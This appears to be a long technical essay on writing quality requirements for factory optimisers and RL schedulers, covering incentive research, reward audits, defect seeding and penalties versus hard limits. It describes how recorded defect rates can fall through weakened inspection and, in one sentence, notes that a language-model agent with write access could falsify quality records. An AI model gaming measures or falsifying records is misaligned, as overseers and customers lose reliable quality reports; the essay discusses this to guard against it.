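Other studies have found little or no loss of quality, and this seems to depend partly on whether anyone can observe the quality. Hong and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Hossain and List in one of the same factories, where bonuses for quantity caused no detectable loss on tasks where managers could observe quality. They also describe a study in which a journal paid academic referees to submit reports on time. The referees' recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, did not get worse, but their comments to the authors, who did not know their names, became slightly shorter.

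Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2012), in *Carrots that Look Like Sticks*, found that a piece rate can even improve quality. They hired temporary workers for two days to prepare mail for a charity. Some earned $9 an hour, and others $8 an hour plus 20 cents per envelope. The piece-rate workers packed about as many envelopes as the others, and packed them better.

Al-Ubaydli and colleagues attribute this to the workers' uncertainty about how closely the employer could check their work. The workers could infer that an employer who pays by the envelope must be able to count envelopes and might well be able to spot bad ones too, so they took more care. The researchers report that a laboratory experiment that varied only the manager's ability to monitor supports this explanation. The study is therefore an exception to the prediction that piece rates harm quality, but the exception depends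 on workers being new to the job and unsure whether anyone is watching.

### What carries over to software

For both workers and AI systems, rewarding one thing takes resources from another. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares people who write employment contracts with people who design AI systems, since both have to turn their goals into rules that leave something out. The resulting conflicts have different causes, however. According to *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), a worker may have interests that conflict with the employer's, while an artificial agent has only the objective that people programmed, so the conflict comes from that objective being incomplete or wrong.

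The size of the effect in the Chinese factories does not carry over to moulding machines. In the factories, the encouraging letter alone raised output by about 9% over normal work, with no significant rise in defects in the main estimate. The workers could apparently work somewhat faster without making more mistakes, and much of the harm came from the bonus drawing their attention away from quality. A moulding machine's defects depend instead on temperatures, times and materials, so engineers have to measure them in trials.

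Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy of weak incentives also has to be adapted for an optimiser. A worker on a fixed wage may still do a decent job out of pride, boredom or concern for the firm, but an optimiser with a constant objective scores every setting the same and so has no basis for choosing a good one. If the moulding software earned a tenth of a point for each cover instead of a full point, it would still choose four seconds. Lowering the reward for output changes the choice only if the objective contains another term that competes with output.

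The closest equivalent to a weak incentive is an objective that stops rewarding output above some level. An engineer could tell the moulding software to make 100 covers an hour and cool them for as long as that rate allows. The software would choose a cooling time of 16 seconds, and the company would earn $98 an hour, not far below the maximum. The engineer needs no data on warping but must know that longer cooling is safer.

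Dividing the work between two systems helps less than dividing it between two people. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one worker and the rest to another, so that rewarding the measurable tasks does not draw effort from the others. Two programs that control the same machine still share its cycle time, so any seconds used for one task are unavailable for the other. A factory gains from the division only if the tasks use different resources, such as when a separate system schedules tool changes during breaks.

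The surprise in the envelope experiment has no counterpart in a set-point optimiser. More inspection does not change how such software behaves unless the results enter its objective or limit its settings. Restrictions, however, work well on software as well as on employees. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that "constraints are substitutes for performance incentives", and that employers rely on them heavily when performance is hard to assess. An engineer can remove a setting from the software's control and, unlike an employer, has no rule to enforce.

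### Auditing three schedulers

Leaving a product property out of the objective does no harm if the optimiser cannot affect it. For each thing the optimiser can change, an auditor therefore has to ask which properties of the product might change with it, and whether the objective or some limit covers them.

Three recent papers on scheduling by reinforcement learning illustrate this. Kröger, Buschermöhle and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Production Scheduling in an Industry-Based Coating Scenario*, trained schedulers for a simulated line that coats metal products in four colours. Yeganeh, Shekari and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication*, trained one for simulated chip factories, using real industrial data. Hoss, Schelling and Klarmann (2025), in *A Production Scheduling Framework for Reinforcement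 Learning Under Real-World Constraints*, built JobShopLab, a simulator where others can train schedulers.

| Work | Terms in the reward, or objectives offered | What the scheduler decides |
|---|---|---|
| Kröger and colleagues | Delay of unfinished products (weight 5), set-up time (0.6), deviation from due date (0.4) | Which colour to coat next, or whether to wait |
| Yeganeh and colleagues | Processing time, idle time, time in violation of corrosion rules, wafer moves, machine utilisation | Which lot a free machine processes next |
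| Hoss and colleagues | Total completion time, lateness, energy use, storage between machines, lead time, flexibility, machine utilisation | When each machine processes each job |

The coating scheduler's reward has no term for coating quality, but the scheduler can do little to affect that quality. It can't change the oven temperature, the thickness of the paint or the time a product spends in the oven. The reward favours less set-up time, most of which is cleaning between colours. The scheduler can reduce cleaning time by changing colour less often or by choosing changes that need less cleaning, such as those between similar colours. Neither shortens the cleaning that a given change requires, so neither should make contamination between colours more likely.

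If a plant also let the scheduler choose how long to clean, the same reward would favour cleaning too little, and contamination would be an omitted defect. Waiting could also cause defects, because products sit in storage between the first coat and the powder coat. If they pick up dust there, the plant needs a limit on waiting time. Examining the reward alone would not reveal either problem.

Kröger and colleagues also counted unfinished products, because a scheduler judged only on set-up time and deviation from due dates could score well by making nothing. Judged on due dates alone, one of their two learning algorithms looked best, with an average deviation of 940 time units compared with 1,144 for the other, but it left about 145 products unfinished compared with the other's 54.

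In a chip factory, the order of work can damage the product because some wafers corrode if they wait too long between steps. Yeganeh and colleagues use a reward that penalises time spent violating the corrosion rules, and a separate filter that blocks any choice that breaks the factory's hard constraints. In one set of tests, their best scheduler trained only on past data raised throughput by 18% compared with processing lots in order of arrival.

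The reward may still have gaps. It is higher for short processing times and does not include yield, so if a factory's faster machines spoil more chips, the scheduler could send more lots to them. Norman and colleagues, in the dispatching work described earlier, treat yield differences between machines as large enough to be worth tuning for. The reward also counts completed wafer moves, so in a factory that reworks faulty wafers, each repeated step would count as another move. Whether either gap matters depends on the factory, and an engineer there could check both from existing records.

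JobShopLab offers a long list of objectives, but product quality is not among them. Hoss and colleagues list machine wear as one reason processing times vary, so a worn machine in the simulator may take longer. In a real workshop, it may also make worse parts. A scheduler trained on the listed objectives would treat a worn machine and a fresh one as equivalent if they took the same time. This omission is serious for precise work on machines in different condition, though harmless for jobs that come out the same on any machine.

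These examples are all schedulers, which usually can't change how a machine works. Set-point optimisers deserve more suspicion because almost every setting they control affects the product. An optimiser that chose the speed of the screwdrivers at the General Motors plant would fail the audit, because the torque check passes weak joints.

Engineers can also look for omissions by running the optimiser in simulation and noting which settings end at the edge of their allowed range. The moulding software ends at four seconds, the shortest cooling time it can choose. This suggests that only that limit prevents even shorter cooling, so the engineer should ask who chose four seconds and why. A setting at its limit is sometimes harmless, as when a conveyor belt runs at its rated speed with no effect on the goods. The method needs a simulation that allows the extreme settings, and it cannot reveal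 an omitted quality that depends on a setting the optimiser leaves in the middle of its range.

### Tracing a product failure to an optimiser

All three scheduling studies used simulations, so none could have produced a faulty product. Kröger and colleagues say that researchers rarely validate such schedulers in real factories. Evidence of actual harm would have to come from plants, through complaints, recalls and accident investigations, and it would be hard to interpret.

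Suppose the solder joints in the earlier circuit-board example begin to crack after eighteen months. An investigator may find that the solder was too cool when the joints formed. To attribute the fault to the optimiser, the investigator would also need to know what temperature it set for those boards, what its objective was at the time, and whether an operator would have set a different temperature. If the factory kept only its output and inspection results, the investigator will probably report only a soldering fault.

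The cause was easier to find in the General Motors case, because the complaints followed a single change of drivers and a sister plant with slower drivers provided a comparison. When an optimiser adjusts a line every ten minutes, there is no obvious point at which to compare quality before and after. The defects may come from a setting that drifts by half a degree a week while materials and staff also change.

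For these reasons, a small number of product failures officially blamed on optimisers would be weak evidence that optimisers are safe. To find out whether its optimiser contributed to a failure, a factory can record the settings the optimiser chose for each batch, the version of its objective and any changes an operator made, and keep these records for as long as the product should last. It can also run an occasional batch at fixed settings. If those boards last longer in use than boards made under the optimiser in the same weeks, that would suggest the optimiser's settings are shortening the product's life. The two General Motors plants provided this kind of comparison by accident.

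## Choosing quality measures that cannot be met by looking less

An engineer who finds that an objective ignores defects will usually add a term or a limit for them. But the optimiser can respond only to the defects that inspection records. If inspection rejects no good units,

recorded defect rate = true defect rate × detection rate

The recorded rate therefore falls when the line makes fewer bad units, but it also falls when inspection catches fewer of them.

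In the invented example, the line's defect rate rises with the fourth power of its speed. If the company wants no more than 0.1% of shipped units to be defective, and inspection catches 90% of defective units, then up to about 0.99% of the units made can be defective. Inspection would record 0.89% of all units made as defective, so the engineer sets the limit on recorded defects at 0.89%. The line can meet this limit at up to about 119 units an hour.

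| Units made per hour | About 119 | 200 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True defect rate | 0.99% | 8% | 8% |
| Detection rate | 90% | 90% | 11% |
| Recorded defect rate | 0.89% | 7.2% | 0.89% |
| Units shipped per hour | 118 | 186 | 198 |
| Defective share of shipped units | 0.1% | 0.9% | 7.2% |

The faster speed in the last column meets the limit exactly as well as the slower speed in the first. About two-thirds more units ship at the faster speed, but customers would receive 14 defective units every hour, compared with one every eight or nine hours at the slower speed.

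A throughput goal would push software that controlled both the speed and the inspection towards the last column. Slowing the line to meet the limit reduces output, whereas weakening inspection increases it, because units that would have been rejected now count as good. Software that controls only the speed can cause a milder version of the problem, since detection may drop as the line speeds up, as it did for the wrenches on the conveyor belt.

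### How recorded defects fall without better products

People can lower the detection rate too, often for sensible reasons such as reducing the false alarms that a strict camera threshold causes. According to Quality Digest, these false alarms measurably reduce throughput and take up operators' time, and factories have struggled to reduce them without letting real defects through.

*Design and Development of a Robust Tolerance Optimisation Framework* (Kogileru, McBride and colleagues, 2025) examined solder inspections of 917 circuit-board parts. The inspection machine had raised 54,019 false flags and found 544 true defects, so inspectors checked about 100 flags for every real fault. The researchers loosened the tolerance for each part so that roughly a fifth of its false flags would pass, unless this would have let a known defect through. False flags fell by 18%, and the machine still flagged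 all 544 defects.

This method is careful, but it relies on the inspectors having recognised every real fault among the flags. If they wrongly cleared some, the new tolerances may let similar faults through with no human check. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) report in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that people's miss rates in visual searches can rise from 10% to 30–40% or more when targets become rare. The studies they review used letters, medical images and luggage rather than circuit boards, and some found the effect only when people learned whether their answers were right. Removing false flags could even help inspectors, because real faults would be less rare among the remaining flags.

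Repeating the adjustment is riskier. One part had 1,756 false flags and no recorded defects, so nothing stopped its tolerance from loosening, and its flags fell by 21%. Ten successive reductions of 21% would remove about 90% of the flags.

*Low Cost Two-Stage Fabric Defect Detection at the Edge* (2026) shows how little a small test can establish about a threshold. A strict threshold caught all 20 defects but also flagged 49.3% of the defect-free images. The usual method of setting the threshold would have flagged only about 1% of them, so a factory would be tempted to move towards it. Even the strict threshold may miss more defects than the test suggests, because the researchers chose it using the same images they tested it on. On new images, catching 20 out of 20 would still be consistent with missing up to 14% of defects.

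False rejects can also fall without weaker detection. In *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (2026), they fell from 576 to 109 per 1,000 good components while the system still caught all 104 defective ones. The researchers left the model and its thresholds unchanged. They added rules for interpreting what the model detected, based on the manufacturer's acceptance criteria.

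Shorter inspection has the same effect as a looser threshold. *DualFusionNet*, a paper on fabric surface inspection, cites reports that manual textile inspectors miss 25–40% of defects and can concentrate for only 10 to 30 minutes at a time. A mill that cut inspectors' breaks would probably record fewer defects. The engine-blade study discussed earlier suggests judging inspectors on time and accuracy together.

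A factory that inspects only a sample can lower its recorded defect rate by choosing units that are less likely to be defective. Suppose half its output is simple brackets, of which 0.5% are defective, and half is complex housings, of which 5% are defective. The true rate is 2.75%, but if nine out of ten inspected units are brackets, the recorded rate is 0.95%. This can happen unintentionally, for example if brackets are quicker to check.

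Managers also have to choose whether to count repaired units as defective. If 80 units in 1,000 fail their first test and operators repair 75 of them, the factory could report a defect rate of 8% or, counting only scrap, 0.5%. Retesting can also hide defects. A unit with an intermittent fault that fails 60% of the time has a 78% chance of passing at least one of three tests. A language-model agent with write access to the quality records could also falsify them.

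### Comparing the measures

No single measure is fast, cheap and hard to game.

| Measure | Delay | Cost | How it can improve while products do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-process signals, such as force or temperature | Seconds | Low once sensors are in place | The optimiser finds settings where the signal no longer matches quality |
| End-of-line tests | Minutes to hours | Moderate, for every unit | Looser thresholds, shorter tests, repeated retests |
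| Independent audits of shipped goods | Days to weeks | High per unit | The factory chooses the units or knows when auditors will come |
| Rework hours | Days | Low if the plant already logs repairs | Staff log repairs as normal production, or inspection misses more defects |
| Warranty returns | Months to years | Low to collect, but each return is expensive | The company shortens the warranty or refuses more claims |

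Only in-process signals are fast enough for an optimiser that acts every few minutes. Some have a direct physical link to a defect. For example, high temperature during grinding can burn the metal. Engineers must still confirm that the link holds at the speeds the optimiser may choose.

Rework hours are a useful check on reclassification. NPR reports that managers at GE Appliances can see how many appliances go to the repair bay and why, and how much scrapped parts cost. Repairs also require labour and spare parts, and their costs appear in accounts that the inspection department doesn't control. If recorded defects fall while spending on repairs stays the same, somebody may have changed what counts as a defect. But rework hours don't reveal looser inspection, because nobody in the factory repairs a defect that inspection misses.

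An audit of shipped goods does reveal it, because the audit samples units that have already passed inspection. In the last column of the first table, where 7.2% of shipped units are defective, an auditor who thoroughly examined 50 random units would find at least one defect about 98% of the time. The auditor must choose the units and should report to someone whose bonus doesn't depend on output. Warranty returns usually come too late to steer production, but they can reveal latent defects that an audit misses.

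### Predicting quality from sensor data

Some factories avoid the delay by predicting quality from sensor data instead of measuring it. Chipmakers call this virtual metrology. A chip factory typically measures only a sample of its wafers. A model learns from that sample how temperature, pressure and gas flow relate to a measurement such as the depth of an etched groove. It then estimates that measurement for every other wafer within moments.

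Such a model can become inaccurate when the process changes. In *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models on the earliest quarter of each of two sets of wafers from an etching process. In the smaller set, of 899 wafers, four models that stayed fixed after training had typical errors of 0.17 to 0.19 on wafers made fairly soon afterwards. On the latest 60% of the wafers, their errors rose to about 1.3, which is worse than always guessing the average of those wafers. A model that the researchers corrected after every measured wafer had an error of 0.21. In the larger set the difference was much smaller, with an error of 0.80 for the corrected model and 0.87 to 1.15 for the fixed ones.

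In the test, the corrected model received each wafer's true measurement before making the next prediction. Many factories could not supply measurements that quickly, and where they take hours, the corrections would come later. Choi and colleagues attribute such shifts to ageing equipment, maintenance and process adjustments. An optimiser adds frequent, deliberate changes to these.

Predictions are least reliable at the settings an optimiser has newly chosen, partly because little or no data exists there. *A Simulation-Driven Digital Workflow Integrating Bayesian Optimization for Early-Stage Process Design* (2026), a study of chemical production, found that its prediction models were noticeably less accurate at operating conditions outside their training range.

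Picking the setting with the lowest predicted defect rate makes this worse. Suppose the optimiser compares 20 settings that all truly produce 2% defects, and the prediction errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of half a percentage point. The lowest prediction will be about 1.1% on average. The model can therefore be right on average across settings and still underestimate defects by almost half at the one the optimiser picks.

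Yeh (2026), in *Simplified Swarm Optimization for Surrogate-Assisted Reliability Design*, measured this kind of error in the design of electronic power modules. Yeh trained prediction models on 60 simulated designs, used optimisers to search for better ones, and ran the full simulation on the designs selected. Predictions of how much a module would warp were off by only 0.5% on average. But the selected designs were at the edge of the permitted range, where the model underestimated stress in the ceramic layer by up to 26%. Yeh then twice added full simulations of selected designs to the training data, which cut the error to between 1% and 10%. None of the checked designs had lower ceramic stress than the best of the original 60. The check was itself a simulation, and Yeh calls the stress results indicative because they depend on how finely the simulation divides the material.

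A model that estimates its own uncertainty can warn engineers about unfamiliar settings. *Forward and Inverse Virtual Metrology for Phototransistor Gain* (Amirabgir, Ferrario and colleagues, 2026) used data from only 13 or 14 production runs of a light sensor. A model using the recipe alone explained 6–11% of the variation in runs it was not trained on, largely because runs differed for reasons outside the recipe. The researchers added a second model whose uncertainty grows as a proposed recipe moves away from those already made, and converted that uncertainty into trust levels for engineers. A factory could stop its optimiser from acting on predictions at the lowest trust level.

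Another approach is to trigger new measurements when the sensor data look unfamiliar. Hahn, Voets and colleagues (2025), in *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction*, tried this in arc welding, where checking a weld means cutting through it. The system triggered new checks at 17 of the 53 stages in which new welding settings were introduced, and ended up about as accurate as a system that received checks at every stage. But it was temporarily less accurate when the settings first shifted, and an optimiser that kept trying new settings would cause such shifts repeatedly.

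General-purpose models still need physical measurements. *Can Semiconductor Virtual Metrology Work with an Off-the-Shelf Model?* (2026) used one pretrained model under six production conditions without retraining it, but only with reference samples measured under each condition. An optimiser can therefore use virtual metrology to choose which settings to try, but somebody has to measure real products before anyone relies on the result.

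### How many units it takes

If each unit has the same chance p of being defective, the chance that n units in a row are all good is (1 − p)^n. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the run must be long enough that a process with a rate of exactly 0.1% would produce it no more than 5% of the time:

0.999^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 2,995

As a shortcut, engineers can estimate how many units to examine by dividing three by the rate they want to rule out. At 119 units an hour, producing 3,000 units takes about 25 hours, and somebody must examine every one thoroughly. If auditors examine only 5% of the output, gathering the same evidence takes three weeks of continuous production.

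A system that changes its settings every hour makes only 119 units at each setting. If all 119 are good, the factory can conclude only that the defect rate at that setting is below about 2.5%, which is 25 times the limit. Combining 25 hours of production can show that the average rate across those settings is low, but one setting may still be bad. If 1% of units were defective in one of those hours and none in the others, the factory would still see no defects about 30% of the time.

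The calculation also assumes that defects occur independently. Persistent failures such as worn tools violate this assumption, so 3,000 good parts made with fresh tools are weak evidence of the quality of later parts.

Even a good process will often fail a test that allows no defects. A line with a true defect rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would pass only 22% of the time. Allowing up to 12 defects in about 19,400 units gives the same protection and passes that line 82% of the time, but the test takes nearly a week at 119 units an hour. *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which stricter approval rules accept fewer bad processes but reject more good ones, especially those close to the limit.

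Factories can learn faster by recording measurements instead of passes and fails. Suppose the only possible defect is a shaft that is too thick, and shaft diameters follow a normal distribution. If the average diameter of 119 shafts is about 3.5 standard deviations below the maximum allowed, the factory can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of its shafts are too thick, so an hour's production is enough. But this depends on diameters still following a normal distribution at the extremes, where the factory has almost no data, and it doesn't work for defects such as a missing screw.

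### Seeding known defects

A factory can measure its detection rate by putting units with known defects on the line and counting how many of them inspection catches. If it catches 11 out of 100, a recorded defect rate of 0.89% implies a true rate of about 8%.

Airports already do something similar. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that inserts images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must retrain. In drug manufacturing, *Integration of deep generative Anomaly Detection algorithm in high-speed industrial line* (2026) tested an AI inspector on products that people had also inspected. The software had to do at least as well as the human inspectors, and a product counted as correctly classified only if the software got it right in at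 least seven of ten runs.

A test before installation cannot show what happens after someone changes a threshold, so seeding known defects has to continue during production. A few seeds are enough to reveal a collapse in detection. If inspection normally catches 90% of defects, it will miss three or more out of five seeds less than 1% of the time. If the detection rate has dropped to 11%, it will miss that many about 99% of the time. Smaller changes take more seeds to detect. Distinguishing 80% detection from 90% takes about 70, but a drop of that size matters because it doubles the number of defects that escape.

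Seeded defects also affect human inspectors. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in only 10% of ordinary trials. Adding trials with a known target and feedback helped the students find more of the real targets without raising false alarms. In a second experiment with two targets, the benefit depended on how often each one appeared in the added trials. Factory inspectors may likewise get better at finding seeded defects but not others, and the detection rate measured with seeds would then be higher than the true rate.

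Tuning a camera system on the seeds can create the same bias. *Automated binary classification of hazelnut X-ray images* (2026) recommends setting thresholds on independent batches that represent actual production. A factory can also keep its test seeds away from whoever tunes the system and replace them regularly, ideally with defects found in recent audits and returns. Seeding cannot help with latent defects.

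### A procedure for choosing the measures

1. Give the optimiser a fast signal, such as recorded defects or a virtual measurement, and pair it with a slow check that it cannot influence. For most products this will be an audit of random shipped units, backed by lifetime tests where latent defects would be dangerous. If the two disagree, trust the audit and stop the optimiser from changing settings until somebody has found the reason.

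2. Seed known defects on every shift, including at the highest speed the optimiser may choose. Divide the recorded defect rate by the measured detection rate, and compare the result with the limit on true defects. Mark the seeds in a way that inspection cannot detect, remove them before shipping and leave them out of the output count.

3. Keep inspection settings outside what the optimiser may change. These include thresholds, inspection time, the choice of units, retest rules and the definition of a defect. The quality department should control them and run a fresh set of seeds before and after every change, even one meant only to reduce false rejects.

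4. Hold each new setting long enough to collect the evidence that the limit requires. On the invented line, that means at least 25 hours of thorough inspection, not one.

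## Choosing between a price on defects and a limit on them

Even with a trustworthy measure of defects, an engineer has to write the quality requirement in a form the optimiser can use. Suppose, as before, that the company wants no more than 0.1% of the units it ships to be defective. The engineer could put a price on each defective unit shipped, or forbid any speed that breaks the limit. Both methods can lead to the same speed on an ordinary day, but they respond differently when prices, materials or orders change.

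The hypothetical production line from earlier shows the difference. When it runs at v units an hour, a share p = 0.005 × (v/100)^4 of its units are defective. Inspection catches 90% of the defective units, so each hour the line ships v(1 − p) good units and 0.1pv defective ones (escapes).

For now, take this curve as exact, although a real one is always uncertain.

### Four forms and how each one fails

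The simplest form is a weighted sum:

maximise good units − w × escapes

The weight w is the price of one escape, measured in good units. Running one unit an hour faster adds 1 − 5p good units and 0.5p escapes, so the optimiser stops speeding up when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

p = 1/(5 + 0.5w)

With a weight of 20, the line runs at 191 units an hour and 0.7% of shipped units are defective. To reduce that to 0.1%, the line has to slow to about 119 units an hour, which requires weighting each escape at about 192 times the value of a good unit.

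The right weight also depends on what a good unit is worth. Suppose a customer with a rush order offers three times the usual price. An escape does as much harm as before, but its penalty is now only 64 times what a good unit earns. The line speeds up to about 153 units an hour, and 0.28% of the units it ships are defective. Customers receive about ten defective units a day instead of three, even though nobody has changed the weight.

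A second form is a penalty that applies only above a threshold:

maximise good units − ρ × max(0, escapes − 0.001 × units shipped)

Here the optimiser incurs no penalty until escapes exceed one per thousand units shipped, and then a penalty of ρ for each escape above that number. At 119 units an hour, running the production line one unit an hour faster adds about 0.95 good units and 0.004 excess escapes, so any ρ above about 238 keeps the line exactly at the limit. This threshold is higher than 192 because each extra unit shipped also raises the number of escapes allowed. If ρ is only 100, the line runs at 141 units an hour and 0.2% of the units shipped are defective.

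This penalty is easier to set than a weight because setting it too high does no harm on this line. With a ρ of 1,000, the line stays at 119 units an hour even during the rush order, which raises the necessary ρ to about 713. A weight of 1,000 on every escape would slow the line to 79 units an hour.

Some software squares the excess before multiplying it by a penalty, a method *Constrained Deep Networks* (2019) describes as common in deep learning. A squared penalty is almost zero just above the threshold, so the optimiser always goes slightly over. With a multiplier of 10,000, the line runs at 121 units an hour on an ordinary day and 125 during the rush order.

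A hard limit removes the exchange altogether:

maximise good units, subject to escapes ≤ 0.001 × units shipped

The optimiser considers only speeds of up to 119 units an hour and chooses the fastest, so the value of output no longer affects the choice. The standard notation in scheduling research already separates limits from goals, with one field for machines, one for constraints and one for objectives. Hoss and colleagues use it to describe JobShopLab, where the constraints include transport, storage space, set-up times and breakdowns. A quality limit would belong in the constraints field.

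A hard limit doesn't reward the optimiser for getting the defect rate below 0.1%, even where doing so would barely reduce throughput. If no permitted setting meets the limit, the optimiser has no solution to return.

The last form is strict priority, also called lexicographic order. The optimiser does as well as possible on the most important goal and uses the next one only to break ties. If minimising escapes comes first, the line runs at the slowest speed allowed, because no gain in output can justify even a tiny increase in escapes. If output comes first, the line runs at 251 units an hour, where good output peaks, and the quality goal has no effect.

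Strict priority works better if the first goal is to keep escapes within the limit rather than to minimise them. All speeds up to 119 units an hour meet this goal equally well, so the choice between them depends on output.

The table compares the forms, assuming that the slowest speed allowed is 60 units an hour.

| Form | Ordinary day | Rush order at triple value |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, w = 20 | 191 an hour, 0.7% defective | 221 an hour, 1.3% |
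| Weighted sum, w = 192 | 119 an hour, 0.1% | 153 an hour, 0.28% |
| Penalty on the excess, ρ = 1,000 | 119 an hour, 0.1% | 119 an hour, 0.1% |
| Squared penalty, multiplier 10,000 | 121 an hour, 0.11% | 125 an hour, 0.12% |
| Hard limit | 119 an hour, 0.1% | 119 an hour, 0.1% |
| Strict priority, fewest escapes first | 60 an hour, 0.006% | 60 an hour, 0.006% |

### The price inside every limit

A company that sets a limit also sets a price, whether or not it works out what the price is. At 119 units an hour, the company gives up output at a rate of 192 good units for each further escape it prevents. Economists call this the shadow price of the limit. On the invented line it rises almost in proportion as the limit gets tighter:

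| Limit on defective share of shipped units | Speed per hour | Implied cost of an escape, in good units |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 207 | 12 |
| 0.1% | 119 | 192 |
| 0.01% | 67 | About 1,990 |

Working out the price that a limit implies is a useful check on a limit chosen because it was a round number. Suppose each good unit earns $10. A limit of 0.1% then implies a price of about $1,920 for each escape, meaning a defective unit that ships. If the unit is a brake part, and one escape in a hundred leads to an accident that costs $1 million, an escape costs $10,000 on average, so the limit is too loose even on financial grounds. At $10,000 per escape, the best speed is 79 units an hour, with about 0.02% of shipped units defective.

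The limit can also be much too strict. Suppose the line makes phone cases that earn $1 each, and the typical escape is a scratched case that costs the company $20 in total to replace after the customer complains. With a price of $20 per escape, the line runs at 191 units an hour and earns about $153 an hour after paying for replacements, compared with $115 under the 0.1% limit.

For the phone cases, a price on defects works better than a limit during a rush order because it lets the line speed up. When each case earns $3, the line makes 221 an hour and the company earns about $531 an hour, compared with $350 under the limit. More customers receive scratched cases, but the company still earns more after replacing them.

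A price therefore suits defects that are cheap and reversible, as long as the company knows what they cost and bears that cost itself. It works badly when defects harm people whose losses never appear in the company's accounts. A constant price is also accurate only if ten escaped defects cost ten times as much as one. If a manufacturer has to recall a product once its failure rate passes some level, the cost jumps at that level, and a limit set safely below it suits the problem better.

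An engineer can also combine the two, so that the price sets the speed on most days and the limit caps it. If the phone-case company charges the optimiser $20 per escape and adds a limit of 1%, the line runs at 191 units an hour on an ordinary day, and the limit has no effect. During the rush order, the limit keeps the line at 207 units an hour, instead of the 221 it would reach with the price alone.

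### Trade-offs that no weight can reach

On the invented line, there is a weight that reproduces any limit. This is because each additional escape buys less output than the one before. Other machines may behave differently. Suppose a machine vibrates most at middling speeds and has three programs:

| Program | Good units per hour | Escapes per hour | Defective share of shipped units |
|---|---|---|---|
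| Gentle | 100 | 0.02 | 0.02% |
| Standard | 118 | 0.11 | 0.09% |
| Fast | 180 | 0.30 | 0.17% |

With a limit of 0.1%, the optimiser chooses the standard program, which has the higher output of the two that qualify. An optimiser that maximises a weighted sum never chooses it, whatever the weight. The standard program makes 18 more good units than the gentle one but also 0.09 more escapes, so it outscores the gentle program only if the weight is below 200. It outscores the fast program only if the weight is above about 326. As the weight rises, the optimiser therefore switches directly from the fast program to the gentle one, at about 286.

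On a graph of good output against escapes, the standard program lies below the straight line that joins the other two, so the trade-off curve has a dent and is non-convex. Maximising a weighted sum can select only points where a straight line can touch the curve without cutting through it.

*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives a mathematical example, which is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x below some level between 0 and 1. The right answer is the x at which sin x equals that level. But minimising a weighted sum, cos x plus a weight times sin x, never finds it. Any weight below 1 leads to π/2, where sin x is 1 and breaks the limit. Any weight above 1 leads to 0, where sin x is much lower than it needs to be and cos x has its worst possible value. *Position* points out that engineers can't easily check for such dents in the trade-off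 curve in advance, because they would need to know the curve near the limit, which means solving the original problem first.

Even where a suitable weight exists, finding it can take many attempts. In one example, a neural network had to work with at least half of its parameters set to zero. Finding the right weight took seven full training runs, but a method that adjusts the weight during training can do it in one.

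In another example, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. Ramirez and colleagues tried 20 fixed weights spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest gave an average of 54% or less, and the six largest gave 75% or more. The adjusting method also has a setting, which controls how quickly the weight changes, and it reached 70% with 15 of the 20 values they tried. Its accuracy was 84%, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest to the target. They acknowledge that a finer search would probably have found a good fixed weight. These experiments concern neural networks, but a factory has the same difficulty finding a weight if each attempt means retraining a scheduler or running a line for days.

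Ramirez and colleagues also argue that a limit makes people more accountable. Raising a limit from 0.1% to 0.3% is a visible change that somebody has to justify, whereas lowering a weight from 192 to 64 can pass for routine tuning. *Productization of Reinforcement Learning in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Yedidsion, Norman and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheduler from Applied Materials that lets users change the reward weights to get the balance of KPIs they want. The paper presents this as an advantage over systems that users cannot adjust, and it probably is for balancing lateness against machine use. But if quality were one of the weighted terms, someone under pressure to deliver could lower the standard without changing any written requirement.

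### When no setting meets every limit

Suppose the factory has promised to ship at least 110 units an hour, and a delivery of poor material doubles the defect rate at every speed. To keep escapes to 0.1%, the line can now make no more than about 100 units an hour, of which it ships 99. If both requirements are hard limits, the optimiser cannot find a speed that satisfies both.

Engineers in the process industries have dealt with this problem for decades. They use model predictive control, in which software repeatedly predicts how a plant will respond over the next several steps, chooses the best plan and carries out only the first step. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) explains that disturbances or model errors can leave such a controller with no plan that meets all its hard limits. The controller then cannot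 send any instruction, so the plant needs a backup controller.

The usual remedy is to replace some hard limits with penalties for exceeding them, like the ρ above. According to *Implementation of soft-constrained MPC for Tracking using its semi-banded problem structure* (2024), a large enough penalty of the right form gives the same solution as the hard limits whenever those limits allow one. Engineers call such a penalty exact. If the limits allow no solution, the controller still produces a plan, but the plan breaks some of them. The squared penalty is not exact, so it let the line drift to 121 units an hour.

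Some limits can safely stay hard. The 2024 paper keeps the limits on the controller's next instruction hard because they usually reflect what the equipment can physically do. *Embedded Online Optimization for Model Predictive Control at Megahertz Rates* (2013) adds limits on how fast an instruction may change, since the controller can always meet them.

With several penalties, however, the result depends on their relative sizes. A penalty of 1,000 for each excess escape is high enough to hold the quality limit on its own. Suppose there is also a penalty for each unit by which shipments fall short of 110 an hour. With the poor material, the limit then holds only if this shortfall penalty is below about 3. If somebody in the delivery department sets it at 10, the line runs at 112 units an hour, meets the delivery promise and ships 0.16% defective.

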